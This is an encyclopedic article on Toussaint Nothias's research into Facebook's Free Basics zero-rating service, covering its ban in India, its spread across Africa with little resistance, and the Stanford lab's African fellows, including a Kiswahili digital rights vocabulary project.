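# Toussaint Nothias on how African civil society responds to Big Tech, platforms and AI

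## Who Nothias is, and the dispute over Free Basics in India, 2010 to 2016

Toussaint Nothias is a communication scholar at New York University who studies how civil society groups, above all in Africa, deal with the largest technology companies. His early research was on journalism, and the Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *Toussaint Nothias Profile* lists papers on how Western reporters write about Africa and on media criticism in Kenya. In 2018 he joined Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab as a postdoctoral fellow. He became its research director and moved to NYU in the autumn of 2023, as Stanford PACS's *DCSL Research Director to Join NYU Faculty* (2023) announced. He is a clinical associate professor in Experimental Humanities & Social Engagement there. An undated profile, CASBS's *Toussaint Nothias*, gives the same post and adds that he is finishing a book on Facebook's Free Basics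 service during a stay at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. The question that runs through his work appears on his project page, the Digital Civil Society Lab's *Free Basics and the African Digital Civil Society*, where he asks what the service's history reveals about civil society's "reliance on, and resistance to, tech corporations".

Free Basics lets people with a mobile phone open a small set of simplified websites without paying for data. In *Access granted*, Nothias (2020) traced how it failed in India and spread through Africa. He approached it through digital civil society, a term he takes from Lucy Bernholz and colleagues for the space between market and state. This space consists mainly of groups that defend digital rights (privacy, free expression, access to information), such as a campaign against state surveillance. Secondarily, it includes groups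 that have come to rely on digital tools for other work, such as a children's helpline with a mobile website. The breadth matters because a company that digital rights groups oppose can also be a supplier to these other groups.

Free Basics relies on zero-rating, a commercial practice in which a mobile operator does not count the use of chosen services against a customer's data allowance. In August 2014, a woman in Lusaka whose Airtel data bundle had run out could still open the app, then called the Internet.org app, and look through vacancies on Go Zambia Jobs free of charge. To follow a link to an employer's own website, she would have had to buy data. Lincoln Daily News described the same split in its report on the launch. A rival jobs board outside the list would also have cost her money, even if its pages were just as small. This difference in price breaches net neutrality, the principle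 that internet providers treat all traffic equally and do not charge different fees for different kinds. Airtel could have given her 20 free megabytes to use on any site without breaching that principle.

### From Facebook Zero to Free Basics

Facebook presented zero-rating, or exempting a service from data charges, as a business before presenting it as philanthropy. In May 2010 it launched Facebook Zero, a text-only version of its site that customers of fifty operators in 45 countries, including Rwanda, Uganda and Ivory Coast, could open without data charges. According to BuzzFeed News' *How Facebook Stumbled On Its Quest to Give Internet Away For Free*, the company's market in rich countries had started to look saturated, and it had noticed new users joining on cheap phones and slow connections. Facebook paid the operators nothing for the data, which they carried in the hope that some customers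 would go on to buy more. Hardly anyone objected, and Google and Twitter soon had zero-rated services too.

Facebook's language changed in August 2013, when Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published a paper asking whether connectivity was a human right. The company also launched Internet.org, a partnership with Samsung, Nokia, Ericsson and other firms to bring the remaining five billion people online. Zuckerberg played down any profit motive, writing that people already on Facebook had far more money than everyone else combined, so serving the rest might not be profitable for a very long time. But Nothias reads Internet.org as a further step in the expansion that Facebook Zero had begun, at a time when WhatsApp was adding a million users a day and Google was testing balloons that could provide internet access to remote areas.

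Zuckerberg made a different case to mobile operators, based mainly on their profit. He presented it in February 2014 at the Mobile World Congress, the industry's annual trade show. Most people who were offline already lived within reach of a signal. A few months later, Rosen (2014), Facebook's product manager for the app, wrote in *Introducing the Internet.org App* that more than 85 per cent of the world's population had cellular coverage but only about 30 per cent used the internet. According to this argument, the others were offline because of the price of data and because they had never seen what the internet was good for. A free sample would address both problems. A text-only sample would cost the operator little to carry, and some of the people who tried it would start paying for the rest of the internet. Zuckerberg's interviewer on stage called the service a "gateway drug". Zuckerberg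 cited trials in the Philippines and Paraguay in which subscriptions and data use had risen.

Operators had reason to hesitate, because Facebook had just agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, whose free messages were replacing some of the text messages that operators charged for. Business Insider's *Zuckerberg goes on charm offensive with wireless carriers at Mobile World Congress* reported that some of them were unhappy with the pitch. A year later Zuckerberg returned to the congress and said that "it works", and that more people were moving up to paid data than would stay on the free services. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted him as basing this on feedback from operators. The whole design depends on that claim, and a company's report of what its partners have told it is weak evidence.

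The app launched in Zambia in July 2014, through Airtel, with 13 services, including Google, Facebook, Wikipedia, a maternal health site sponsored by Johnson & Johnson, the Zambian government's app and a women's rights organisation. Tanzania, Kenya and Ghana followed within six months. In March 2015 Facebook's *Highlights from Mark’s Keynote at Mobile World Congress* (2015) put the app's reach at more than 500 million people in six countries, a figure that included everyone who could have used it, whether or not they did.

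### Save the Internet

India was Facebook's main target because only 15 per cent of Indians were online in 2013, which left about a billion potential users. Zuckerberg met the prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi in October 2014, and early in 2015 the app arrived through the operator Reliance Communications. Within weeks the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published a 118-page consultation paper on services such as WhatsApp and Skype that compete with telephone companies. Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist and activist, took it as a sign that the regulator regarded zero-rating as inevitable, and called a lawyer friend, Apar Gupta. The two had just won a Supreme Court case against a law that the authorities had used to punish online speech.

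The campaign that formed around them was called Save the Internet. Waging Nonviolence's *How India saved the Internet* describes several of the campaign's members, including Amba Kak, a lawyer who had studied zero-rating for a master's degree at Oxford, and Kiran Jonnalagadda, the founder of a hacker collective, who built the website. Volunteers across the country fitted the work around their jobs and studies, coordinating on the messaging tool Slack.

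The campaigners based their case on net neutrality. They argued that Facebook was making itself a gatekeeper by choosing which sites were free, and that it chose without transparency and with a Western bias that hurt Indian services. Pahwa told BuzzFeed News that the cost of a connection mattered in India, rather than its speed, and that Facebook and its partners have the advantage if people can open them for free but must pay to open their rivals. A small head start can then grow large, since people join the social network their friends already use. Facebook more or less conceded this when it promised developers that joining the app would help them establish their brand early in emerging markets. The campaigners also disliked the name Internet.org, because "Internet" suggested the whole internet and ".org" suggested a charity.

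Gurumurthy and Chami (2016) report in *Internet governance as 'ideology in practice'* that users had sent TRAI more than a million emails in support of net neutrality by the time the first consultation closed in April 2015. The retailer Flipkart dropped its plan to join a similar scheme run by Airtel, and the travel site Cleartrip pulled out of Internet.org. In May, 67 organisations from around the world published an open letter to Zuckerberg. Facebook conceded some details by opening the platform to any service that met its technical requirements, and in September it renamed the app Free Basics.

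Nothias attributes the campaign's success largely to its members' backgrounds and skills. Most were urban, middle-class developers, technology workers, journalists or lawyers. They ran blogs, petitions and Reddit forums, and lobbied Indian chief executives on Twitter. They also borrowed freely from the American campaign for net neutrality, including its hashtags. The comedian John Oliver had made the subject popular in the United States, so Pahwa recruited the comedy group All India Bakchod, which made three videos. The campaign's argument also suited Indian politics at the time. Modi's party presented the technology industry as key to India's future, and a rule that protected Indian start-ups from an American giant fitted both that programme and an older anti-colonial feeling. Nitin Pai, who co-founded a policy think tank, said that "foreigners talking down to Indians" would backfire.

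Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, of the Indian organisation IT for Change, are less enthusiastic about the Save the Internet campaign. They read 23 of the formal rebuttals that organisations and individuals sent to TRAI, of which 16 opposed differential pricing and seven supported it. Eleven of the opponents wanted the full internet to be publicly provided to people who could not pay, but Save the Internet did not. It shared Facebook's belief that the market would connect people, and disagreed with the company only over net neutrality. That probably made its demand easier for the government to accept, since banning certain tariffs costs the treasury nothing.

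Facebook replied that its critics could afford the internet, while the people it wanted to reach could not. "Who could possibly be against this?" Zuckerberg asked in an op-ed that the World Economic Forum (2016) quoted. The reply has force, because the campaigners were all online and four in five Indians were not. Facebook told TRAI that its data from more than 35 countries showed Free Basics bringing people online faster and encouraging them to use the wider internet. Operators added that suppliers of water, gas and electricity also vary their prices, and that nobody had produced evidence of harm. Facebook's managers did not always hide the company's commercial interest. Chris Daniels, a vice-president, told BuzzFeed News that more people online was good for Facebook and good for the world, and saw no need to choose between the two. Facebook's position on net neutrality was weaker, because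 in 2014 it had signed a petition for an open internet in the United States.

Facebook's campaign for Free Basics did not help its case. On 9 December 2015 TRAI opened a second consultation, this time specifically on differential pricing, and later that month it had Reliance suspend Free Basics. Facebook responded with billboards, television spots and newspaper front pages, at a reported cost of $44 million. One advertisement featured Ganesh, a farmer in Maharashtra who had supposedly doubled his yield with techniques he learned through Free Basics. Facebook also sent its Indian users a notification that let them forward a ready-made message to the regulator. Counts of these messages differ. According to Waging Nonviolence, Facebook claimed 16 million, of which TRAI accepted 1.6 million. BuzzFeed News reports 1.9 million people, and Gurumurthy and Chami report 1.35 million messages.

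Even the lowest of these figures is far above BuzzFeed's count of nearly half a million people who wrote in against the service. The extra responses did little to help Facebook, because its template declared support for "digital equality" without answering TRAI's questions. Save the Internet also provided a template, but it addressed the questions and opened in the sender's own email program, where people could edit it. TRAI asked Facebook to have its users submit revised responses, received none, and accused the company of reducing the consultation to a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll".

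### The ban, and the question it left

TRAI ruled on 8 February 2016. Its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* forbid operators to vary the price of data according to content, or to make any deal that has the same effect, for example through a refund. An operator that breaks the rule faces a penalty of 50,000 rupees a day, up to five million. Operators may cut prices for emergency services, and they may give data away if the customer can use it on the entire internet. Free Basics could not meet that condition because it offered only a selected list of services.

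TRAI granted that cheap access to part of the internet might bring in people who would later pay for all of it, but it saw a weakness in Zuckerberg's pitch. If people were offline because they could not afford data, it was unclear how they would find the money to move on from the free version. Meanwhile, operators would shape how a largely unconnected population understood the internet. TRAI thought clearer terms and conditions would not solve this, because people can judge the internet properly only after using it. It also expected large companies to out-bargain small ones for a place in such schemes. It considered judging each scheme on its merits, as the United States and the European Union did, but decided that this would be slow and uncertain and would favour whoever could pay for the legal fight.

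The point about affordability is a good argument against Facebook's claims about price, but a weaker one against its claims about awareness. Michael Buckley, Facebook's vice-president for communications, had in mind a family that already spent $11 a month on telecommunications and might shift some of it to data once they had seen what they could use data for. TRAI had no figures on how many such families there were. The ban did not connect anyone either. Gurumurthy and Chami point out that TRAI had received proposals for publicly funded access but did not address them in its ruling, and that by May 2016 it was consulting on free-data schemes that internet companies might run without the operators.

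Free Basics kept spreading after the Indian ban, particularly in Africa, although many observers took the ban for the end of the service everywhere. Airtel's African subsidiary had announced during the Indian dispute that it would launch Free Basics in all 17 of its markets. No campaign on the Indian scale followed in Africa, and when Zuckerberg compared the opposition he had met in the two places, he said that "Africa is the opposite". Nothias found the absence of such a campaign hard to explain. Anti-colonial feeling was alive in African politics, and Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, like India, had seen the growth of technology industries, online activism or both. African activists also knew the arguments, since groups from Uganda, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria had signed the open letter of 2015.

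## Why Free Basics met little resistance in Africa, 2016 to 2022

Before explaining why no African campaign formed, Nothias had to find out where Free Basics was running. In July 2019 Facebook's Internet.org website listed 65 countries, 30 of them in Africa, but the site had been dormant for years. He therefore used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, to open the Free Basics landing page as if from each African country. Where the service was live, the page named the local operators that carried it. Elsewhere, the address redirected to a general Facebook site. His VPN provider had no server in Seychelles or South Sudan, so he checked the operators' own websites for those two countries.

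Nothias found Free Basics live in 28 African countries, including Botswana, which was missing from Facebook's list. Congo, Morocco and Chad no longer had the service, and Egypt had banned it. In total, 32 African countries had offered Free Basics at some time since 2014. Facebook's list of operators was also out of date. It omitted Safaricom in Kenya and MTN in Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, and still included Vodacom in Tanzania, which had stopped offering the service. His check could not measure how many people used Free Basics, and Facebook does not publish that number. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, Nothias says the work took him hours over several months and that Facebook could have supplied the same information in minutes.

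He also used Media Cloud, a news database at MIT, to count stories about the service in about 1,500 English-language sources between 2013 and 2019. India was the main focus of 61.85 per cent of them (1,529 stories). Nigeria came third, after the United States, with 4.85 per cent (120 stories). Coverage collapsed after the Indian ban, which helps explain why so many observers thought the service had ended. But the count would miss any debate in the French, Arabic or Portuguese press, which many Africans read.

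### A quieter Facebook

Nothias's first explanation is that Facebook changed its approach after India. Zuckerberg had once given long interviews about the project to reporters from TIME and Wired, but Facebook stopped advertising it. Internet.org stopped tweeting in October 2016 and stopped issuing press releases and posting on Facebook in 2017. On his first trip to sub-Saharan Africa, in August 2016, Zuckerberg visited technology hubs in Lagos and Nairobi and met developers, whereas in India he had gone to a village to talk about development.

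Facebook also funded projects that were harder to object to. One was Express Wi-Fi, which it brought to Kenya with the internet provider Surf. Local entrepreneurs sold cheap data packs for a nearby hotspot, using billing software that Facebook had built. Customers paid, but they got the whole internet, so the complaint that Free Basics favoured a few sites did not apply. Kenya had 100 of these hotspots in February 2017 and 1,100 in September 2018. Retailers could add Free Basics to the package, which Surf's chief executive said was popular. Nothias therefore calls Express Wi-Fi a "discreet backdoor" for the older service. Facebook also invested in fibre-optic lines in Uganda and South Africa, and in internet exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another.

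Facebook's dealings with civil society bear most directly on Nothias's question about reliance and resistance. In November 2015, during the dispute in India, Facebook opened an incubator with the Praekelt Foundation, a South African non-profit known for mobile health services. The incubator helped 100 organisations build versions of their websites for Free Basics. These included the World Food Programme, Save the Children and two South African organisations, the investigative journalism centre amaBhungane and the children's rights group Childline Gauteng. A free website is useful to a helpline whose callers cannot afford data.

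Facebook later partnered with groups closer to digital rights. Before Cameroon's 2018 presidential election, it co-sponsored a symposium in Yaoundé on elections and digital rights. That October, Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation that had been through the incubator, agreed to check posts for the platform. In February 2019, Facebook marked Safer Internet Day with more than 20 organisations in 15 African countries, including Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights organisation that was to host workshops. Nothias thinks the company probably wanted to prevent bad publicity after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and the violence that social media had helped to spread in Myanmar.

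In 2020, Anri van der Spuy of the policy think tank Research ICT Africa said that Facebook was funding "so many civil society people", including some whom nobody would suspect, and paying for them to attend conferences. She called this "soft and hard lobbying". Her comments appear in *Inside Facebook's new power grab*, an article that the research centre CETRI reposted.

Facebook's support for civil society groups is a weak explanation for the lack of resistance in 2016. Its partnerships with Africa Check and Paradigm Initiative came more than two years after the Indian ban, when Free Basics had already reached most of the African countries it would ever reach. The incubator came early enough to have had an effect, but few of the members Nothias names defend digital rights. He also identifies no group that softened its criticism after taking Facebook's money. His evidence shows that the company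 built up goodwill and dependence over several years, which may have mattered more for later disputes than for the one over Free Basics.

### Governments as the nearer threat

Sherifah Tumusiime, a Ugandan social entrepreneur, had planned to write a blog post on the dangers of Free Basics, repeating the "war cry" of the Indian activists. But on 18 February 2016, election day in Uganda, her government blocked social media and mobile money, and she wrote about that instead. In the post, published in March, she said that "the state has turned against its own" and that discriminatory schemes like Facebook's were no longer the main problem.

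Nothias's second explanation is that African digital rights groups had more urgent things to fight, and he takes her post as the best example of this. According to a study he cites, governments restricted internet access during about a third of the elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. A later shutdown in Cameroon lasted 230 days. Africtivistes, a pan-African network of online activists, formed in late 2015 mainly to oppose state censorship. Established organisations such as KICTANet in Kenya and CIPESA in Uganda also gave priority to opposing attacks by governments.

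The law offered little protection. By early 2018, only 22 African countries had a framework for privacy or data protection, while 43 required mobile operators to record the identity of anyone who registered a SIM card. No African country had enacted net neutrality rules. India had none either when its campaign began, but its regulator had asked the public for comments, which gave campaigners a decision to influence and a deadline. Nothias mentions no African regulator that did the same. This difference may explain the limited resistance in Africa as much as the activists' other worries do.

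Egypt banned Free Basics, and in four other African countries an operator announced it but never launched it. In two of these, Sierra Leone and Burkina Faso, Airtel stopped operating shortly after its announcement. Nothias sees state influence, rather than campaigning, behind the outcomes in Egypt, Zimbabwe and Uganda. Egypt reportedly acted because Facebook refused to let the government monitor the service's users. Facebook said more than 3 million Egyptians had used the service, 1 million of whom had never been online before (Fortune, 2016). In Zimbabwe, the operator Telecel was due to launch Free Basics in January 2016, but the government took a majority stake in Telecel a few weeks earlier. In Uganda, internet freedom had declined steeply before the election, and a tax on social media was under discussion.

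Nothias writes only that repression "likely" explains the failed launches in Zimbabwe and Uganda, and he cites no statement from Facebook or the operators. Sources also disagree about whether the launch in Uganda failed. *Facebook's Free Basics Is an African Dictator's Dream*, a 2016 article from Nairobi that the Ugandan group Unwanted Witness reposted, lists Uganda among the countries where people could use the service.

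### Was zero-rating worth fighting?

African specialists also disagreed about whether zero-rating did any harm. Research ICT Africa generally defended it in a 2016 report, which Nothias quotes, as a useful way to get online for people who were new to the internet or had to watch their spending. The organization also argued that regulators should leave zero-rating alone where a free offer helps a small operator win customers from a dominant one. That argument applied to Airtel, Facebook's main partner in Africa, which was generally not the largest operator in its markets at the time. But in 2019 Nothias found Free Basics on Safaricom in Kenya and MTN in Nigeria, the largest operators in those countries, where the same argument counts against zero-rating.

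The argument about access is harder to dismiss, because mobile data is expensive relative to income in Africa. Nothias (2022), in *The visual features of Facebook's "free" access*, cites Alliance for Affordable Internet figures showing that in 2020 a gigabyte cost 5.8 per cent of an average monthly income across Africa and 24 per cent in the Central African Republic, against 0.7 per cent in the United States. Van der Spuy said that people had to choose between data and a loaf of bread for their children, and that "you can't be highbrow about this".

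A ban would also have taken away something people already used. Zero-rated offers were common in Africa before Free Basics and kept spreading alongside it. In South Africa, the operator Cell C made Facebook and Messenger free in July 2015, and Vodacom followed in January 2017, according to Mogotlane (2026), in *Instagram joins SA’s zero-rated revolution*. A 2018 South African industry report found that poorer people were as likely to use Facebook as richer people. Its researchers credited zero-rating and Facebook Lite, a version of the app that uses less data. In India, by contrast, Free Basics was barely a year old when the regulator stopped it.

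### The groups that objected

Unwanted Witness, a group founded in 2012 by bloggers, writers and human rights defenders, did oppose Facebook's plans, and it published its objections in October 2015. Its *Internet.org to Africa* repeats the Indian argument about net neutrality but gives more space to surveillance. If all traffic passed through one gateway, a government could block or watch it in a single place. Uganda had a law that let the state intercept communications and no clear law on data protection. Internet.org had also barred the sites it carried from using encryption, a problem the open letter of 2015 had raised too. Facebook did give way on encryption by allowing secure connections.

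The "Dictator's Dream" article expressed the same fear. The Kenyan state owned 35 per cent of Safaricom. In 2008, Airtel and other Kenyan operators had complied when the government asked for data on more than 1,000 users whom it accused of instigating violence after an election. Facebook replied that Free Basics gave governments no more power to restrict content than they had on the wider internet. The Egyptian case supports both sides, because the government did demand special access, but Facebook refused even though it lost the market.

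These objections complicate Nothias's separation of Free Basics from state repression, because Unwanted Witness saw repression as a reason to oppose Free Basics. The group's later actions fit his account better. It was still posting about zero-rating in June 2016, but that November it sued the Ugandan government and eight internet providers over the shutdown. Dorothy Mukasa, its director, later told APC, an international network of such groups, that this kind of case was "a big part of our work".

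In May 2015 an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2015) also reported that entrepreneurs and activists across North and East Africa were organising against Internet.org at two upcoming conferences. So African activists did object, and the question is why their objections never grew into a mass campaign.

Nothias's evidence that internet shutdowns drew activists' attention away from Free Basics is circumstantial. He worked from company material, news reports and activist groups' publications. The Digital Civil Society Lab says the research also drew on "informal interviews" with African activists, but the article does not list them among its sources. Tumusiime is the only person in the article who says outright that a shutdown made her change the subject. Comparing countries would test the explanation better. If shutdowns diverted activists, groups in countries without shutdowns should have campaigned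 harder against Free Basics, but Nothias does not examine whether they did.

Nothias also calls India the outlier, because Free Basics spread with little resistance almost everywhere else. If he is right, conditions particular to Africa cannot fully explain the weak resistance there. Few countries had India's mix of skilled campaigners, a receptive government and an open consultation, and that may be enough to explain most of the lack of resistance.

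### What people got for free

Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, took the first close look at how Free Basics worked for users in Africa. For *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017), researchers tried the app in their home countries of Ghana, Kenya, Colombia, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. They judged it on usability, quality of connection, language, content and privacy.

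Kofi Yeboah tested Free Basics in Ghana on the operator Tigo. The main screen offered 16 services, most of them American or European, including ESPN, Disney and AccuWeather. The few local ones included a jobs board, a marketplace and two news sites that mostly repackaged stories from elsewhere. He found no email, no Twitter and no government website. He could search with Bing, but nearly every result he followed led to a notice that data charges would apply. In his account, published by Global Voices, he also complains that pictures and videos had disappeared from the news sites and from Facebook itself.

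The study describes what the app contained, but a handful of testers cannot show how millions of people used it. Facebook's own figures on use are more favourable. A representative said in 2016 that around half of users were paying for the full internet within 30 days. But many users had been online before Free Basics, including about two in three in Egypt by the company's count, so the figure does not show that the app persuaded them to pay.

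In May 2020 Facebook introduced a successor called Discover, which gave people a small daily data allowance for any website, with images and video removed. This addressed the oldest objection to Free Basics, that Facebook chose the sites. Facebook named four countries where it was testing Discover, none of them in Africa. Nothias repeated his VPN check and found Discover in Malawi too, as he told Rest of World for *How Facebook Discover replicated many of Free Basics’ mistakes* (2021).

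His 2022 essay argues that removing pictures is an editorial act, even when a company presents it as a way to save data. He borrows the term "form moderation" from Lucy Pei, Benedict Olgado and Roderic Crooks, who studied Discover in the Philippines. It means controlling how a page looks, whereas content moderation means controlling which posts people may see. On Discover, Facebook's own site kept its features, but most other websites appeared as rows of grey boxes with a message to use data to see the photos. Yahoo did not work at all, because visitors had to read an image to prove they were human.

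Nothias thinks this changes which news organisations people can read. In Myanmar, the manager of one news site on Free Basics told researchers that Facebook had approached other local outlets, but they lacked the skills to maintain a stripped-down version of their sites. In Zambia, the media scholar Wendy Willems found news sites pasting whole articles into Facebook posts so that readers would not have to pay to follow a link. The Zambian case is more worrying for African journalism because those publishers gave up visits to their own websites to reach readers who could not afford to visit them. Each case is a single example from other people's research, and in 2022 Nothias was still studying the effect on news in several African countries.

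In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal company documents, that technical faults had led operators to charge users, without their knowledge, for data that Facebook had promised would be free. The charges reached about $7.8 million a month in the year to July 2021. Nothias has since put the year's total at nearly $100 million, which assumes that charges were at their peak every month. *The Cost of Meta’s Free Basics* (Human Rights Research Center, 2026) reports that the monthly figure rose from $1.3 million to $7.8 million. If it rose steadily, the total would be about $55 million. Both totals cover all the countries involved, and the African share is unknown. According to the same internal company documents, the free services brought in about 10 million new users a month in the second half of 2021.

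Facebook, by then called Meta, soon gave up much of what it had built around Free Basics. In February 2022, TechCabal's *Meta quietly shuts down its low-cost internet program across Africa* (2022) reported the end of Express Wi-Fi, which Kenyans had been unable to use since December 2020. Later that year the company closed its whole connectivity division while cutting 11,000 jobs, according to The Verge (2022).

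Free Basics has survived. The Human Rights Research Center wrote in September 2026 that it still ran in more than 55 countries, but Facebook was already giving that figure in 2020. Nothias counted it in 29 African countries that year, and there seems to be no newer count for Africa. Zero-rating now also covers other Meta products. In South Africa, the operator Telkom gives customers 30 megabytes a day to use on Instagram when their paid data runs out. They can scroll and send messages, but they have to buy data to post.

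## The Digital Civil Society Lab's work with African partners, 2019 to 2023

While Nothias was studying African digital rights groups at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab, the lab was also funding some of their leaders. Its practitioner fellowships give activists and other non-academics money to carry out a project. 'Gbenga Sesan of Nigeria held one from 2019 to 2021, and Julie Owono and Nanjala Nyabola became fellows in 2020 and 2021. All three defend digital rights in Africa, but they differ in how closely they have been involved with the technology companies.

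Nothias seems to have played a small part in the fellowships. He led the Lab's research agenda, postdoctoral programme, courses and events for scholars, according to his biography in *Decolonizing Data, One Language at a Time*, a booklet by Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues (2023). The biography does not list the practitioner fellowships among his duties. He worked with the fellows mainly by publishing alongside them and by chairing or speaking at events where they spoke.

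### Sesan, Owono and Nyabola

Sesan runs Paradigm Initiative, which had joined Facebook's Safer Internet Day in 2019 and has offices in Nigeria, Cameroon, Tanzania, Togo and Zambia. His fellowship project was Ayeta, a toolkit for digital rights activists whose work puts them in danger. Stanford PACS's *'Gbenga Sesan* describes a toolkit that would contain security tips, case studies, a list of people who could help, and possibly model press releases for a group to adapt after an incident. Sesan drew on six years of Paradigm Initiative's training workshops.

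*How Africans Can Prepare for Internet Shutdowns* (Sesan 2023) addresses a danger from governments, citing a count of nine shutdowns in seven African countries in 2022. Sesan's choice of this subject, as head of a large digital rights organisation, supports Nothias's view that African groups had more urgent opponents than Facebook. Sesan also argues that digital rights mean little to people who are not online, and he has worked with companies to connect them. Before founding Paradigm Initiative, he led the Lagos Digital Village, a joint project of Microsoft, the Lagos State government and a youth charity.

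Owono is the executive director of Internet Sans Frontières (Internet Without Borders). Stanford CCSRE's *Julie Owono* describes her project as helping African civil society groups work with the platforms to detect disinformation and hate speech before it went viral. She was also one of the first members of the Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to review its decisions about what people may post. In a 2023 interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre, she said the Board's purpose was to supply the "checks and balances" that content moderation needs.

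She criticised the platforms while serving on the Board. In 2021 she said that activists had warned companies to invest more in content moderation, by adding moderators and explaining the platforms' rules to the authorities (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2021). The Board, however, can only overturn Facebook's decision on a particular post. It cannot make the company hire more people who understand African languages and politics.

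Owono is equally wary of governments. In July 2022 a Kenyan state commission threatened to ban Facebook after the campaign group Global Witness reported that the company had accepted hate-filled advertisements. Owono took the hate speech seriously but opposed the ban in *Banning Content Platforms is Not a Solution to Hate Speech*. In August 2026, while still on the Board, she complained in Africanews' *Who controls Africa's digital voice* that governments were using cybercrime laws to prosecute people for what they said online.

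Nyabola, a writer and researcher in Nairobi, has been a more direct opponent of Facebook. She wrote the 2016 "Dictator's Dream" column that Unwanted Witness reposted from the American magazine Foreign Policy. Part of her case was that police in Baltimore had used Facebook data, obtained through a company called Geofeedia, to help them watch Black Lives Matter protesters. She argued that Free Basics was worth the gamble only for people who believed their governments had their best interests at heart.

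The three fellows and Nothias each wrote an essay for a collection of 20. Stanford PACS's *Decoding Digital Democracy in Africa* describes the collection as a joint project of the Lab and the group Democracy in Africa. Nic Cheeseman, a professor of democracy at Birmingham, and Lisa Garbe, a researcher at St Gallen, edited the collection. Nothias, Owono and Nyabola spoke at its launch in June 2021.

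Cheeseman summarised the collection for The Conversation with Idayat Hassan, another contributor. They write that Nothias argues technology companies' dominance lets them shape how people use the internet while pretending to make it more affordable. Owono reports the accusation that Facebook was "dumping" Free Basics on Africa. In trade policy, dumping means selling goods abroad so cheaply that local producers cannot compete. This is a stronger charge than the Indian campaigners' complaint about unequal prices, and it needs evidence that Free Basics held back African services, but the summary names no such services.

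Owono also blames weak content moderation partly on Facebook and Twitter, which had not invested heavily in African experts who could recognise false news and hate speech. Cheeseman and Hassan also point to the number of languages and the volume of posts, so more money would not solve the whole problem. They do not describe Sesan's or Nyabola's essay.

### A Kiswahili vocabulary for digital rights

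Nyabola's fellowship project grew out of a campaign whose public response had disappointed her. In February 2019 the Kenyan government announced the Huduma Namba ("service number"), a digital identity scheme that would store biometric data centrally. She recalled in the 2023 booklet that everyone over six had 30 days to register at the local chief's office, and that people who did not would be unable to get a passport or birth certificate. Kenya had no data protection law at the time.

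Critics of the Huduma Namba also said the government had done nothing about how the existing identity card system discriminated against certain ethnic groups. The Nubian Rights Forum and others went to court. Nyabola (2024), in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, writes that the High Court stopped registration until the state dealt with several problems, including the missing law.

The activists had won, but Nyabola remembered asking herself, "Where is everyone?" She told Jovanovic Padejski in *Breaking the Language Barrier on Digital Rights in Africa* that language was a big part of the answer. Campaigners would speak Kiswahili but switch to English for technical terms, as in "ni muhimu sana kulinda privacy yako" (it is very important to protect your privacy). Most Kenyans learn English at school, but few speak it as their main language. Kenyans from different ethnic groups use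 Kiswahili to talk to each other.

The Stanford grant came in December 2020. It paid for Nyabola to take a break from campaigning and bring together Kiswahili scholars from Kenya and Tanzania, who met online to work through a list of 52 terms. Kimani Njogu, a Kenyan linguist who led the workshops, told Quartz that the group first defined each English term, then either adapted it to Kiswahili or created a new word.

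Nyabola distinguishes three ways of forming the words, one of which was to derive them from existing Kiswahili words. The scholars based a term for surveillance on *kudoea*, to covet, because someone covets your information. The booklet gives this term as "udokezi", but the lexicon, which Chimerah, Juma and colleagues published as *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali*, has "udukizi".

Other words came from English through *utohozi*, which Nyabola translates as "stealing". The scholars changed the sounds of a foreign word until it fitted Kiswahili but still seemed familiar. "Algorithm" became "algoridhimu" in the booklet and "alogaridhimu" in the lexicon. The booklet is an edited transcript of speech, so the lexicon is probably more reliable for spelling.

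Where neither method worked, they invented a word or adopted one that someone else had invented. Nyabola's example was "nyavuti", which she described as a little-used Tanzanian word for "program". The lexicon's definitions instead use the loanword "programu".

Chimerah and colleagues wrote more for people who want to defend their rights than for programmers. Their list of Swahili terms includes freedom of association, identity theft and revenge pornography, and several of its last entries concern equipment for disabled people, such as braille displays. They translate artificial intelligence as "akili unde" and net neutrality, the principle at the centre of the Free Basics dispute, as "usawa wa mtandao". A Kenyan campaigner could now make the Indian case for net neutrality entirely in Swahili.

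The team put the words on flashcards, with English on one side and Kiswahili on the other, and made a set of 54 playing cards. Nyabola said there were 54 words, but the lexicon has 52 numbered entries. A pack of cards with two jokers has 54, which may explain the difference.

Nyabola gave all the materials away for free and aimed them mainly at young people. Amnesty Kenya distributed them in schools, and 54 teachers attended half-day workshops. The project also worked with the BBC's Kiswahili service and set up a $1,000 prize for science fiction and other speculative stories in Kiswahili, according to the Kiswahili Digital Rights Project's *Digital Rights Projects*. Nyabola wrote for Taifa Leo, Kenya's main Kiswahili newspaper, about political parties that had registered people without their consent. The paper published the piece but then stopped communicating with her, for reasons she does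 not know, although she had offered to write for free.

Njogu told Quartz that a term is useful only to the extent that people use it. Nobody can yet judge the project by that standard. In her 2024 article, Nyabola reports that teachers found the workshops engaging, but she gives no figures on how many people have taken up the words. Follow-up workshops to examine how well the method worked were still being planned. She gave out the cards "with no expectation of use" because she thinks donors distort African projects by demanding proof of progress, such as a 50-page report on how often people cited each word. Her complaint is fair, but a small survey of students who had received the cards would have cost little.

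Her larger claim, that people cannot organise to defend rights they lack the words for, is also hard to test. She points to mobile money, which Kenyans can use in English or Kiswahili and which became very popular. But mobile money also met an obvious need, and language may have had little to do with its success. Her comparison of Kenya and Tanzania is a bigger problem for the claim. Tanzania had Kiswahili terms for much of digital technology but no data protection law when she was writing, while Kenya had won its law through a lawsuit, using an English vocabulary. She attributes the difference partly to the lack of major court challenges in Tanzania. Having the words may still help a movement grow.

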